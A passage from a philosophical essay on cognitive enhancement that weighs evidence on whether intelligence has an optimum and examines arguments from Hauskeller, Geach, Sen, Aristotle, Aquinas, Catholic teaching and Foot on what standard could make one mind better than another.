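bushes per minute. It is highest, at 0.104, if she leaves each bush after about 2.9 minutes. If she leaves too early she spends most of the day walking, and if she stays too long she spends it looking for the last few berries.

Suppose a drug makes people stay 2 minutes longer. A distractible picker who used to leave after 1 minute now leaves after 3, and her rate rises 39 percent, from 0.075 to 0.104. A more patient picker who used to leave after 3 minutes now leaves after 5, and her rate falls 9 percent, from 0.104 to 0.095. The drug increases persistence by the same amount in both pickers but helps only the one who had too little.

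Some experiments have found this pattern. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File reported that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and colleagues tested amphetamine on a task in which people look for a word that connects several others. The drug improved the performance of people who usually did badly and worsened that of people who usually did well.

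Some of the difference in results like these can arise by chance. A person who does badly one day partly through bad luck will tend to do better the next, with or without a drug, and a person who was lucky will tend to do worse. Researchers can guard against this by measuring people's usual performance separately from the sessions that compare the drug with a placebo. Even a convincing inverted U would show a peak only in the effect of one drug on one task. It wouldn't show that intelligence has a peak, just as having a best time to leave a bush doesn't mean a person can be too good at picking berries.

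### When less of an ability is better

In 1968 the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described Shereshevskii, a man whose memory seemed to have no distinct limits but who complained that he was bad at remembering faces. Most people recognise a face by a few of its features, but Shereshevskii noticed every change of expression, so the same face looked different to him each time. Luria concluded that such a memory was probably better than was good for him.

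Forgetting details can sometimes improve a person's judgement. Del Giudice and Crespi explain that one can learn a concept such as "dog" either by remembering every dog or by keeping an average of them. Memories of individual dogs represent the variety of real dogs more faithfully, but judgements based on them depend heavily on which dogs one happened to meet. The average gives steadier judgements of new animals but is systematically wrong about unusual ones. Which method works better depends on how many examples there are and how noisy they are.

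Shereshevskii is weak evidence for this, though. He was one man, his mind was unusual in other ways, and nobody can tell from his case whether his memory caused his trouble with faces or both had another cause. Some people remember their own lives in extraordinary detail, a condition called hyperthymesia or highly superior autobiographical memory. Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, cite research showing that it can interfere with everyday life. That is a reason to be careful about perfect recall of one's past, but we can infer little from it about the smaller improvements in memory that most people would like.

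Earp and colleagues argue that reducing an ability can be an enhancement. They discuss giving soldiers propranolol, a drug that might make their memories of war less intense, and treatments that might weaken a woman's love for a man who abuses her. Grief counsellors can suffer so much with their clients that they can no longer do their jobs, and might benefit from feeling less empathy. These people need not be ill. Even ordinary nerves can ruin a concert, which is why many musicians take beta blockers.

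These cases are puzzling if enhancing a function means making it do more of what it normally does. Earp and colleagues prefer the welfarist account, on which an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises their chances of a good life in their circumstances. Reducing a function can therefore be an enhancement, just as increasing it can. Earp and colleagues also suggest that every trait probably has a best range for a given set of conditions, with harm above and below it.

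The argument is convincing for memory of trauma or sensitivity to other people's pain. They also apply it to intelligence, and write that very high intelligence directly reduces many gifted people's well-being. Unlike the claim about soldiers' memories, this one has an obvious test, which is whether people with higher scores have worse lives beyond some point.

### Whether higher ability stops paying off

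*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the popular idea that intelligence stops mattering, or starts to do harm, above an IQ of about 100 or 120. It used four long-running studies of representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom, with 48,558 people in all. The studies had measured people's cognitive ability when they were young and then followed them, in one case from 1957. Brown and colleagues asked whether a curve described the relation between ability and each outcome, including education, income, health, depression and social life, better than a straight line did.

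Brown and colleagues found no such threshold. Higher ability went with better results on most outcomes. A straight line explained between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variation between people, depending on the outcome, and allowing the line to curve explained another 0.1 percent on average. Some curves were more pronounced, but they generally did not reappear in the other studies or in later surveys of the same people. They conclude that greater ability is virtually never a disadvantage.

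That average is less informative about the very top because few people are there. Suppose an outcome rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, then stops rising at some level. If ability is normally distributed, the benefit of allowing for this bend would be roughly as follows.

| Level at which higher ability stops helping | Extra variation that a bend would explain |
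|---|---|
| IQ 100 | 0.8 percent |
| IQ 120 | 0.2 percent |
| IQ 130 | 0.05 percent |

A halt at 100 would stand out against an average of 0.1 percent, and a halt at 120 would produce a figure about twice that average. A complete halt at 130 could easily pass unnoticed, since few people score that high. A representative group of 48,558 would include about 1,100 people with IQs above 130, some 66 above 145 and one or two above 160.

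Other data mostly agree with Brown and colleagues. Clearer Thinking, a website that ran its own study of IQ, found only small differences between low, average and high scorers in how strongly IQ was related to various outcomes, except for a score for being a good employee. Gladstone and Barrett (2023) compared the cognitive ability of 5,858 British children at age ten with their finances as adults. Financial stress changed linearly with ability, but debt was highest among people of average ability and lower at both ends.

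The curve for debt can't show which level of ability is best. A person may have little debt because he has plenty of money or because no bank will lend him any, and a large mortgage may be a sign of confidence. A similar problem affects a Swedish study from which Big Think draws the moral that cognitive ability can only take you so far. The study found that the highest earners are not the most intelligent people, but that could be true even if extra intelligence raised everyone's pay, because luck, ambition and family connections might decide who gets to the very top.

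### Happiness and mental health

Income and education are only part of a good life, and the evidence on well-being is more mixed. *Personality and Other Lifelong Influences on Older‐Age Health and Wellbeing* reviews research in which intelligence at age 12 predicted people's health at 52, including their visits to the doctor and days of sick leave. It finds that intelligence predicts well-being less strongly than it predicts health, and some of the studies it cites suggest that intelligence has little relation to well-being in older people.

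On average, clever children don't seem to be more prone to mental illness than other children. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a 2023 review, reports that people with high cognitive ability do better at school and work, live longer and are less likely to develop physical or mental disorders. This is hard to reconcile with Earp and colleagues' remark about the gifted unless they meant a minority. Some very intelligent people are surely unhappy because of their intelligence, perhaps because it leaves them bored or lonely, but an average can't show how many.

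*An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* (2024) estimated that higher intelligence reduces well-being, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the optimistic view. The study used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited genetic differences as a kind of natural experiment. If genetic variants associated with higher intelligence also go with lower well-being, intelligence may be the cause. The study also estimated that greater well-being raises intelligence, and that staying in school improves well-being independently of intelligence.

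The method works only if the variants affect well-being through intelligence alone, which is hard to guarantee when so many genes have small effects on many parts of the brain. The result therefore casts doubt on Brown and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't refute it. It also doesn't support the idea of a peak. In the same study's observational data, curves fitted no better than straight lines. If intelligence does lower well-being, it may do so at every level, not just among the most intelligent.

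### Single abilities and general ability

There is good evidence that a person can have too much of a single ability, such as persistence, recall of the past or sensitivity to others. The best amount depends on the task and on the rest of the person's mind. Natural selection may have put the average person near the best level for past conditions, but there is no reason to expect one level to be best for a taxi driver, a soldier and a mathematician today.

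Higher general ability, by contrast, goes with better results in most parts of life up to an IQ of about 130, the range where there are plenty of people to study, though the link with happiness is doubtful. If human intelligence has an optimum for these outcomes, it would have to be above that range. But this evidence comes from existing people, whose intelligence developed with a particular upbringing and set of genes. A treatment that raised someone's IQ from 100 to 130 might not give them the same outcomes as someone who reached 130 without it, especially if it took resources from some other ability.

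The same data can't show what would happen if everyone's ability rose. Some of the advantage of a high score comes from being ahead of other people competing for jobs and university places, and that part would vanish if everyone improved equally. Other benefits, such as understanding a doctor's instructions, would remain.

Data are thin above an IQ of 145, and there are almost none above 160. Brains like ours presumably have some physical limit, since they need energy, have to fit through a pelvis and depend on cells that can only signal so fast. But that limit needn't be an optimum, because more ability could still be useful right up to it, and a mind built from other materials wouldn't have to stop there.

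## The argument that a better mind requires a purpose

Researchers who compare intelligence with income, health or debt first have to decide which outcomes are good. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2013) doubts that anyone can say in general what would make a human being better. In 1998 the biologist James Watson asked critics of genetic engineering why we shouldn't make better human beings by adding genes, if we could. Hauskeller starts from this question and points out that Watson assumes we already know what a better human being would be and lack only the technique.

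### Hauskeller's argument

His reasoning has five steps.

1. Enhancing people means making better human beings.
2. "Better" needs a standard that separates good human beings from less good ones.
3. We can reasonably ask what makes a better car, because people build cars for something.
4. Nobody built human beings for anything.
5. A drug or an implant can therefore make someone better at a task, but there is no universal measure of a better human being.

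A car buyer who wants to save fuel might prefer a Japanese car, and one who worries about crashes might prefer a German one. Hauskeller thinks it would be futile to argue about which is better simply as a car. The buyers could settle the question only if cars had a single function, such as moving people over the ground as fast as possible. He expects even less agreement about what makes a person better. Watson hoped that genetics would rid the world of "stupid children" and "ugly girls", while others would put moral goodness or happiness first.

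The fifth step draws on how people use drugs such as Ritalin, a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention disorders. Healthy people take it to get through some task, and if it works, they become better at that task but not, in Hauskeller's view, better as human beings. Whether the change is desirable depends on whether the task is worth doing and who benefits from it, and sometimes the only beneficiary may be the company that sells the drug.

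Hauskeller doesn't say in this chapter what human beings are for, and he uses the lack of an answer to cast doubt on the whole project of enhancement. In *Better Humans?*, a review of Hauskeller's book of the same name, Miah (2013) finds him just as sceptical about defeating ageing and improving beauty. Hauskeller thinks improving beauty is impossible because our standards of beauty depend so much on the human form.

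The fifth step follows from the others only if nothing except a purpose could supply a universal standard. Hauskeller partly defends this assumption by finding problems with other candidates, such as happiness and control over one's own life. But the contrast between people and cars still depends on that assumption.

### What "good" takes from its noun

The logic of the word "good" gives this assumption some support. In *Good and Evil*, the philosopher Peter Geach (1956) argued that nothing is simply good. It can only be a good car, a good knife or a good something else. "Red" is a different kind of adjective. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. Nobody could discover in this way that it is a good car. "Good" works like "big" in this respect, since a big flea is an animal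 but not a big animal.

The name of an instrument implies its purpose. Geach says that people who don't know that hygrometers are for measuring humidity don't really know what "good hygrometer" means. Other nouns, such as "event", have too little meaning to set a standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event. If "human being" also has too little meaning to set a standard, then "better human being" has no definite meaning.

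Geach didn't draw that conclusion. He admitted that it is much more difficult to get from "man" to "good man", but he thought it could be done. His examples show that an adjective can depend on its noun without the noun implying a purpose. A big flea is one that is large for a flea, whether or not fleas have a purpose. Size is an easier case than goodness, though, because everyone can measure fleas and elephants in millimetres, while someone has to decide what to measure in a mind.

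Other philosophers reject Geach's claim that nothing is just plain good. As Almotahari and Hosein (2014) explain in *Is anything just plain good?*, Geach took this claim to refute consequentialism, which judges actions by how much good they bring about. An obvious difficulty for Geach is that people who call a nuclear missile bad don't usually mean that it might miss. If things can be good or bad outright, one could rank minds by how much good they lead to, and it would matter even less whether minds have a purpose.

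In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre gives a historical version of the argument, claiming that "man" was once a functional concept, as "watch" still is. We can't understand what a watch is without knowing that it is for telling the time, so we can call a watch good if it keeps good time. An essay in The New York Review of Books uses the same example and says that philosophers from Hume to Hare believed nobody could give such an account of human beings. According to *The Master Argument of MacIntyre's After Virtue*, MacIntyre thinks the word "good" has lost the context that once made it intelligible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* adds that he considers present-day society a "culture of emotivism". Emotivism is the theory that moral judgements only express approval or disapproval, so on that theory Watson's "better" would only express approval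 of clever children.

If MacIntyre is right, people once agreed on how to infer what a good human being is from what a human being is. That would explain why talk of better human beings now seems incomplete. It wouldn't show that human beings ever had the function people believed they had, or that only such a function could provide a standard.

### Whether the standard has to be a purpose

A natural cave isn't for anything, but walkers caught in a storm will agree that a dry cave is better than a flooded one. Their standard comes from what they want. Similarly, an accountant who has trouble concentrating can judge a treatment by how many mistakes remain in her accounts, without first settling what thinking is naturally for.

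A natural purpose would not be enough to provide a universal measure of a better human being. Cars have purposes, and Hauskeller's two buyers still disagree, because knowing what cars are for doesn't settle how much fuel a given gain in safety is worth. The same problem would arise with any of the ends philosophers have proposed for human thinking. If we existed in order to understand the world, someone would still have to weigh deep knowledge of one subject against some knowledge of many. Since there is no universal measure of a better car either, the lack of a purpose can't be the whole reason why there is none for human beings.

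Judging whether something is an improvement does require a standard. Roduit, Heilinger and Baumann (2015), in *Ideas of perfection and the ethics of human enhancement*, hold that every ethical assessment of enhancement requires at least one reference point. Those they find in the debate include safety, justice, autonomy, authenticity and human nature. Human nature is the closest of these to a telos, but someone could judge a drug by its safety without appealing to human nature.

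### Comparing two options without knowing the best

A standard also doesn't have to include an ideal. Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, criticises political philosophers who begin by asking what a perfectly just society would be like. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help us compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Sen applies this to the United States, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance at the time. We could hardly deny that insuring everyone would make the country more just, even if all its other problems remained and kept it from being perfectly just.

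Knowing the ideal may not even help us compare options that fall short of it. One society might fall short of perfect justice by restricting liberty and another by sharing wealth unfairly, and a description of the perfect society doesn't settle which failing is worse. The same problem arises in comparing two minds if one lacks memory and the other lacks judgement. Comparing options two at a time need not identify a best one, because some pairs may have no ranking. Sen thinks people can still do a great deal with the pairs they can rank.

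We can compare McKinley with Kilimanjaro without referring to Everest, but we still have to choose where to measure from, and that choice can change the answer. McKinley's summit is about 300 metres higher above sea level, but Kilimanjaro's is more than 16 kilometres farther from the Earth's centre because the Earth bulges at the equator.

*Evaluating human enhancements* (Roduit, Baumann and Heilinger, 2015) accepts that comparisons are useful but argues that they are short-sighted without an ideal. It quotes an example by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in which a society scores 50 on a scale where 100 is perfect justice. The society can move to 70 and later to 80, or to 55 and later to 95, but it cannot get from 70 to 95. Anyone who compared only the first steps would choose 70 and end up 15 points worse off.

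This is a good warning against judging a treatment by its immediate effect. A drug that helped a child this year might leave her with fewer possibilities at twenty. But the choice in Robeyns's example depends on the 80 and the 95, and on knowing which steps lead to them, not on the 100. Going to 55 first would still be better if the scale had no top.

Roduit and colleagues also argue that more intelligence, empathy or strength will at some point stop being an improvement, and that we can't know when without an ideal. But a cook can salt a soup a little at a time and stop when more would make it worse, without having a perfect soup in mind. The best stopping time for a machine with limited time to think came from a similar comparison. In both cases we find the best level by making comparisons, so we can't need to know it before we make them.

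Roduit and colleagues are more convincing when they say that supporters of enhancement often have an ideal they don't mention. Someone who wants to leave every choice to the individual may be assuming that the best life is one of independence and self-mastery, and that assumption needs a defence like any other. But Roduit and colleagues use "ideal" very broadly. It can be a list of things that everyone needs enough of to live well, and they expect people to revise it. Such an ideal is a standard that doesn't have to describe the best possible human being.

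### Minds that are better in every respect

If one mind is at least as good as another in every respect people care about, and better in at least one, people can judge it better without choosing how to weight those respects. Leike and Hutter proved that no mind surpasses another in this way across all computable environments, but people care about far fewer things than that.

How many minds this would rank depends on how many respects there are. Suppose two people chosen at random are compared on n abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, the chance that one or the other was ahead in all of them would be 2 × (1/2)^n. But mental abilities tend to be positively correlated. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, as it would if a general factor accounted for half the variation in each ability. The gap between the two people in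 each ability then behaves like a random number for that ability minus a random number shared by all of them, where all n + 1 numbers are independent and have the same distribution. The first person is ahead in everything if the shared number is the smallest, which has a chance of 1/(n + 1). The second person has the same chance, so the chance that either is ahead in everything is 2/(n + 1).

| Number of abilities | Chance that one person leads in all, unrelated abilities | Chance that one person leads in all, correlation of 0.5 |
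|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 6 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 | 0.2 percent | 18 percent |
| 20 | 0.0002 percent | 10 percent |

With ten abilities, fewer than one pair of people in five would have a clear winner. The method should be more useful for comparing a person with her earlier self, because a treatment or a lesson may leave most abilities unchanged. A woman who learns a quick way to check her sums is better at arithmetic and probably no worse at anything else.

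But a single loss is enough to prevent a verdict on whether a mind is better overall. Hauskeller cites research in which children with higher IQs at age eight were more likely to have depressive symptoms from thirteen onwards. Other studies have found that clever children are no more prone to mental illness than other children. If raising a child's intelligence did make her sadder, though, her parents would have to weigh the gain against the loss. People may also want opposite things from the same ability. A patient might want to weaken the memory of a traumatic event, while a court might want to preserve it.

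We may also struggle to tell what a far superior mind is better at. Eden and Moor (2009), in an abstract for a conference on computing and philosophy, claim that we can neither understand nor cogently evaluate at least some kinds of human enhancement, including the amplification of intelligence. They say it raises two paradoxes, the "intelligence horizon paradox" and the "value paradox", which they name but do not explain in the abstract. They conclude that it is unclear in what sense "strong transhumanism" could or should be a well-defined goal. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present limits. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, similarly calls posthumanity an unintelligible concept with no moral force.

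Doubts about a distant goal don't apply to every step toward it. A patient can compare his memory before and after a treatment without knowing what a posthuman would remember. Sometimes people can even rank minds well above their own, as when a weak chess player sees which of two grandmasters has won. He learns who plays better chess, but not whether the winner has worthwhile aims.

### Better thinkers and better human beings

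People who want to raise intelligence can reject Hauskeller's first step and claim only that enhancement would make people better thinkers. Geach's point about nouns supports this claim. He observes that we can call someone a good burglar without commending him, and that a good tennis stroke is not necessarily a good human act. A crook could likewise be a better thinker than a saint. Hauskeller would agree about the crook. He quotes a *Time* article's vision of legions of cancer researchers on smart drugs and a wiser class of Wall Street executives, but thinks the executives would be far more likely to use their improved brains to get richer.

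People disagree less about what makes thinking good, at least for a single task, than about what makes a human being good. People who can't agree whether courage matters more than kindness will agree that a proof with a gap in it is worse than one without, and that someone who keeps forgetting the start of an argument will struggle to judge its end. Geach says that a man can have a good eye or a good stomach whatever anyone's tastes are, and much the same seems true of a good memory for names.

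People will agree less about who is the better thinker overall if one person is quick and inventive and the other is slow and accurate. They will disagree more if "thinking" is defined more broadly. If it includes judging what is worth doing, a better thinker is close to being a better human being, and people will again disagree about what makes a human being better.

### How circumstances change the weights

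Hauskeller can accept nearly all of this. He never denied that people can become better at particular tasks. But he can answer that someone still has to decide which respects count and how to weigh them against one another, and no choice will suit all circumstances.

Hauskeller's most detailed case concerns eyewitnesses. In 2010 the legal scholars Anton Vedder and Laura Klaming proposed improving witnesses' memories with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses into the brain. They called this an enhancement for the common good, because courts rely on witnesses, memory is unreliable, and everyone except criminals wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. Hauskeller objects that sharing an aim doesn't commit people to everything that serves it. Constant police surveillance would also help to catch criminals, but people want privacy as well as protection. The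 treatment might also bring back memories that traumatise the witness, so a more accurate memory that is clearly better as evidence may still be worse for the person who has it.

The weights also depend on the society a person lives in. Better concentration helps a person get ahead where people compete for places, and might matter less where they mostly cooperate. The weights depend on people's values as well. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear what very clever terrorists could do, and want compulsory treatments to make people more moral. John Harris, who usually agrees with Savulescu, accused them of giving up freedom for security. Even someone who values freedom above everything faces a difficulty, because an implant that lets a pilot fly a plane by thought might also let his superiors manipulate his mind.

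These are good reasons to think that no universal measure of a better mind exists, but not to think that no mind is ever better than another. A thick coat is better than a thin one in January, even though it is worse in July. Mukerji and Nida-Rümelin, in *Towards a Moderate Stance on Human Enhancement*, recommend judging enhancements case by case, partly because enhancement is so hard to define. That is sensible advice if the weights change from case to case.

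Anyone who says that a treatment improves a mind therefore has to say in what respects, for whom and in what circumstances, and how much any losses matter. This part of Hauskeller's argument survives, but it requires only a standard, which is weaker than requiring a telos or an optimum. A nurse deciding whether to take a stimulant on night shifts could meet this requirement by comparing the mistakes she would expect to make, and how badly she would sleep the next day, with and without the drug. She doesn't need to know what human beings are for or what the best possible mind would be like.

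## Purposes proposed for human intelligence

Hauskeller's argument depends on the claim that human beings have no purpose. Many philosophers and theologians think they have one, and so do some enthusiasts for machine intelligence. If any of these thinkers is right, thinking has a purpose, and a better mind might be one that serves it better. Some of their proposals imply that nearly every gain in intelligence is an improvement, others give no guidance on gains above the normal level, and few imply that there is a best mind.

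### Aristotle on reason

In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what living well consists in. He observes that the good for a flute-player or a sculptor lies in doing their work well, and that the same should be true of human beings if they have a function. He looks for a function that only humans have. Plants also live and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves a life of action that involves reason. He concludes that the good for a human being is to use reason well over a complete life.

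The weak point is the claim that human beings have a function. Boise State University's *The Function Argument* (2021) breaks the reasoning into premises, and the argument depends mostly on two of them. Aristotle thinks it would be absurd if carpenters and shoemakers had functions but human beings had none, or if eyes, hands and feet had functions but the whole person had none. Neither inference is safe. Shoemaking has a purpose because people want shoes, and a scrap heap has no function even though every part in it may once have had one.

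Aristotle was more cautious than this summary suggests. George Mason University's *Notes on Nicomachean Ethics I.7* shows that he puts an "if" before each important step of the argument. Lacewing, in *Aristotle's function argument*, adds that "function" is a misleading translation of the Greek *ergon*, which means a thing's characteristic activity and is closer to "functioning" than to "purpose". This makes the argument easier to accept, since people obviously do reason, but it doesn't show that what people characteristically do is good for them. Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that people also differ from other animals in making fire, having sex in all seasons and killing for fun, and nobody thinks that doing more of these would make someone a better human being. An Aristotelian can answer that reason is different because it affects how people do everything else, including making fire.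 This is a good argument that reason is important, but it doesn't prove that the best reasoner is the best human being.

In Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. He considers cleverness admirable if the goal is good and villainy if it is bad. A drug that helped a swindler plan further ahead would therefore increase his cleverness but not his practical wisdom. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is close to a measure of cleverness in this sense, because it scores an agent by how much it gets of whatever the environment rewards.

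In Book X of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle ranks contemplation, or understanding the world for its own sake, above every other activity. He argues that the intellect is the best thing in us, that we can contemplate for longer than we can do anything else, and that we want nothing from contemplation beyond itself. On this view more understanding seems to be better, and Aristotle gives no level at which to stop. He rejects the proverbial advice that mortals should think only mortal thoughts, and urges people to live by what is divine in them as far as they can. The only limits he mentions are practical, since a philosopher also needs food, health and friends.

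Aristotle held that the gods contemplate too, so contemplation isn't a purpose only for humans. This fits badly with Book I of the Nicomachean Ethics, where he excluded perception from the human function because oxen share it. It also exposes a weakness in any standard based on what humans alone can do. If an engineer built a machine that reasons, the good of a woman in another city would hardly change, so if reasoning is good for her, it must be for some reason other than its rarity.

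### Aquinas on truth

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that each mental power has its own object, as sight has colour and the intellect has truth. An error is therefore a failure of the intellect, much as blindness is a failure of the eye. In the *Summa Theologiae* he supports this by describing curiosity. A man who sees an eclipse wonders what caused it and isn't satisfied until he knows. Since that cause has a cause of its own, Aquinas concludes that the search can end only in seeing the essence of the first cause, which is God.

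If the purpose of intelligence is to know God, it has a definite direction but not necessarily an optimum. Aquinas held that no created mind can know God completely, so there is always more to understand. He also held that God could always make something better than any given creature, which would mean there is no highest possible mind. Similarly, someone calculating pi makes progress with every digit but never reaches a last one.

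Aquinas applied the standard to angels as well as human beings. He thought that angels grasp at once what people have to work out step by step, and that higher angels understand more through fewer ideas. He therefore accepted that there could be minds better than ours, but he didn't think natural intelligence determines who gets closest to the final end. He held that those who love God more will see God more fully, so a man with a poor memory could get closer than a brilliant man who loves God less. On this account, a treatment that made people quicker at geometry might improve their intellects without bringing them closer to what their intellects are ultimately for.

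Many people would refuse to argue about purposes in nature. The essay *human nature and the transhuman* (2023) excludes traditional natural law arguments from public debate about transhumanism, because philosophers since Descartes have widely rejected final causes in the material world as unknowable. It calls for a conception of the natural that agrees with scientific consensus and shared intuition. A follower of Aquinas can reply that questions aim at true answers, whether or not rocks have purposes. For example, a traveller who asks when the train leaves wants to know the right time. But this shows only that the traveller has a purpose, which he adopted because he wants to catch a train. Aquinas's view also requires that the intellect be for truth even in someone who would rather have a comforting answer.

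### Current Catholic teaching

In January 2025 two Vatican departments applied this tradition to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*. They object to using "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines. AI researchers judge a system by whether it gives appropriate responses, "regardless of how those responses are generated", as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. By contrast, the document describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, which God fashioned "for the assimilation of truth". Following Aquinas, it describes two sides of this faculty: *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. A student uses *ratio* to check each line of a proof, and *intellectus* when she finally sees why the theorem has to be true.

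The argument for this purpose is partly theological and partly based on experience. The Vatican quotes Aristotle's remark that all people by nature desire to know, and says that asking why things are as they are is innate to human reason. It argues that reason can always go beyond what it has achieved, so the search has no finite end within the created world, though it finds its highest expression in openness to God. The document encourages science and technology, and does not imply that people already know enough or think well enough.

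It also doesn't treat a higher test score as an improvement of the whole mind. Its examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others would miss, indigenous peoples who know the cycles of the land, and a friend who finds the right word. It ranks caring for one another above knowing many things. By this standard, a man who got better at logic but worse at friendship might have become less intelligent.

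The Vatican holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, because it lacks a body and a personal history and works within a logical and mathematical framework that has inherent limits. Elsewhere it writes more cautiously that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Even if machines never think, they could help people learn, as a telescope helps an astronomer, so the purpose of assimilating truth might still give people a reason to build better ones.

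Pope Leo XIV addressed the improvement of human beings more directly in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter on church teaching that the Vatican issued on 25 May. Paragraphs 115 to 118 criticise transhumanism and a more radical posthumanism, whose supporters hope that humans, machines and the environment will merge until humanity surpasses itself. The National Catholic Register's commentary, *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, treats these paragraphs as one of the central parts of the letter. According to the commentary, Leo's first argument against both movements is that limits are essential to human identity and experience.

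If Leo is right, a being without limits would not be a better human being, because it would not be human. But his argument counts much more clearly against abolishing human limits than against moving them. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800, and people are still mortal. Similarly, someone who could remember twice as many names would still forget some.

Critics often object that a purpose known by faith can bind only those who share the faith. This is presumably why it matters to the commentator that Leo begins with limits that every culture knows, rather than with the creation of man in God's image. The reply succeeds in part. An atheist can accept that people are limited and curious, and that much of what they value, such as courage, would make little sense without limits. But she has no reason to accept that anyone made her intelligence for truth. Without that claim,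 curiosity is a desire most people have, and they can choose to follow it or to prefer comfort, money or sleep. The objection doesn't show that the Catholic view is false, and believers may still judge an enhancement by it.

### Natural goodness

Philippa Foot tried to find a purpose in living things without appealing to God. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that we evaluate human beings the same way we evaluate plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots to stand up in the wind, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. An owl that can't see in the dark is defective whether or not anyone wants anything from it, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt.

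Foot took the logic of such judgements from Michael Thompson, who studied sentences like "the domestic cat has four legs". These describe a life-form, or how a certain kind of creature lives. They aren't statistics. A three-legged cat doesn't refute the sentence about cats, and Thompson also noted that the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die long before they can breed. A life-form also provides a standard, since an individual that lacks something its kind needs to live that way is worse off in that respect. Foot added that not every feature counts. She assumed that the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird, so a blue tit without one wouldn't be defective.

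Human beings need more than survival and offspring. Among these further needs, Foot mentions the ability to learn a language and enough imagination to follow stories, join in songs and laugh at jokes. By her standard, a treatment that gave a child these abilities would clearly be an improvement. Raising an adult's IQ from 110 to 140 is much less clearly one, because human life doesn't seem to require it. In an earlier essay, Foot contrasted cleverness with wisdom, which she thought anyone of ordinary ability could attain if they really wanted it. Her standard therefore sets a level of intelligence that is enough, but no best level above it.

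In Foot's theory, each living kind has its own standard. Owls' and moles' eyes can each be good for their own kind, but nothing in the theory ranks owls above moles. If enhancement changed people so deeply that they lived in a different way, the new beings might have a new life-form. They could be good or defective by their own standard, but the theory gives no basis for saying that becoming one of them was an improvement. Aquinas similarly argued that God can make something better than a given creature but can't improve that creature's nature while leaving it the same nature, just as he can't make four larger and still have four.

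Defenders of enhancement can answer that most real proposals are too modest to turn people into another kind of creature. A woman who takes a memory drug still talks, works, falls in love and grows old. People have also changed their way of living many times, by farming, writing and going to school, without anyone supposing that they had become a different kind of being. It is hard to say how much change would be too much, and Foot's theory offers little help, because Thompson's sentences describe a way of life that already exists and nobody can observe the life of a being that doesn't exist.

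In 1995, John McDowell raised a different problem by imagining a wolf that acquired reason. Ordinary wolves hunt in packs because that is how wolves live, but the rational wolf could ask why it should, and the answer "because wolves need to" might not persuade it. If the same is true of people, intelligence allows them to step back from their natural purpose and ask whether to serve it. Foot replies that needs such as friendship and keeping promises give people reasons, and that someone who ignores them is reasoning badly. Whether this is convincing depends on whether one already thinks that practical reason has to answer to human needs.

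### Bad traits in human nature

Allen Buchanan argued in *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009) that human nature is a poor guide because it contains both good traits, such as the capacity for friendship, and bad ones, such as cruelty and hatred of strangers. If some of the bad traits are natural, changing human nature might be the way to make people better. He saw no reason to assume that removing the bad traits would also remove the good ones.

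Tim Lewens reached a similar conclusion from biology. Modern biologists define a species by its ancestry and range of variation rather than by an essence that all its members share. In a 2012 passage quoted by Vaccari, Lewens concludes that the only respectable notion of human nature left is an extremely permissive one, covering "the reliable dispositions of the human species as a whole". Such a notion offers no ethical guidance about enhancement, and it means that human nature has changed often. Commenting on Lewens in *Human nature and respect for the evolutionarily given*, Powell thinks that the same facts about evolution and development create problems for critics of enhancement who assume that people have a "given" biological potential.

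Foot and Thompson can answer that a trait may be common in a species without being part of its life-form. Most laboratory mice develop tumours if they live long enough, but nobody would include tumours in a description of how the mouse lives. Cruelty could likewise be common among people and still be a defect. We can judge a mouse's traits by whether they help it to grow, survive and breed. Foot can't use that test to show that cruelty is a defect and friendship isn't, because she holds that the human good is more than that. It is hard to see how anyone could sort human traits without some prior idea of which ones are good, so Buchanan seems right on this point.

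One response is to define human nature more modestly. Löffler, in *The Plasticities of Human Nature*, is wary of essentialist definitions because they invite authoritarian misuse and ignore human evolution, and defines human nature as the sum of people's typical properties, structures and capabilities. Heilinger (2014), in *Anthropological Arguments in the Ethical Debate about Human Enhancement*, observes that people mostly use ideas of what it is to be human to restrict enhancement, but thinks such ideas can be important in assessing it. Both positions are reasonable, but people's typical capabilities include slow arithmetic as well as language, and someone still has to decide which to increase.

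At the other extreme, the transhumanist Hughes (2007), in *Beyond Human Nature*, calls human nature an illusory concept that places no ethical limit on enhancement. If so, human nature can't support enhancement either. Vaccari makes this point about Lewens's argument, arguing that a mere distribution of traits gives no reason to accept or reject a change.

### Normal function

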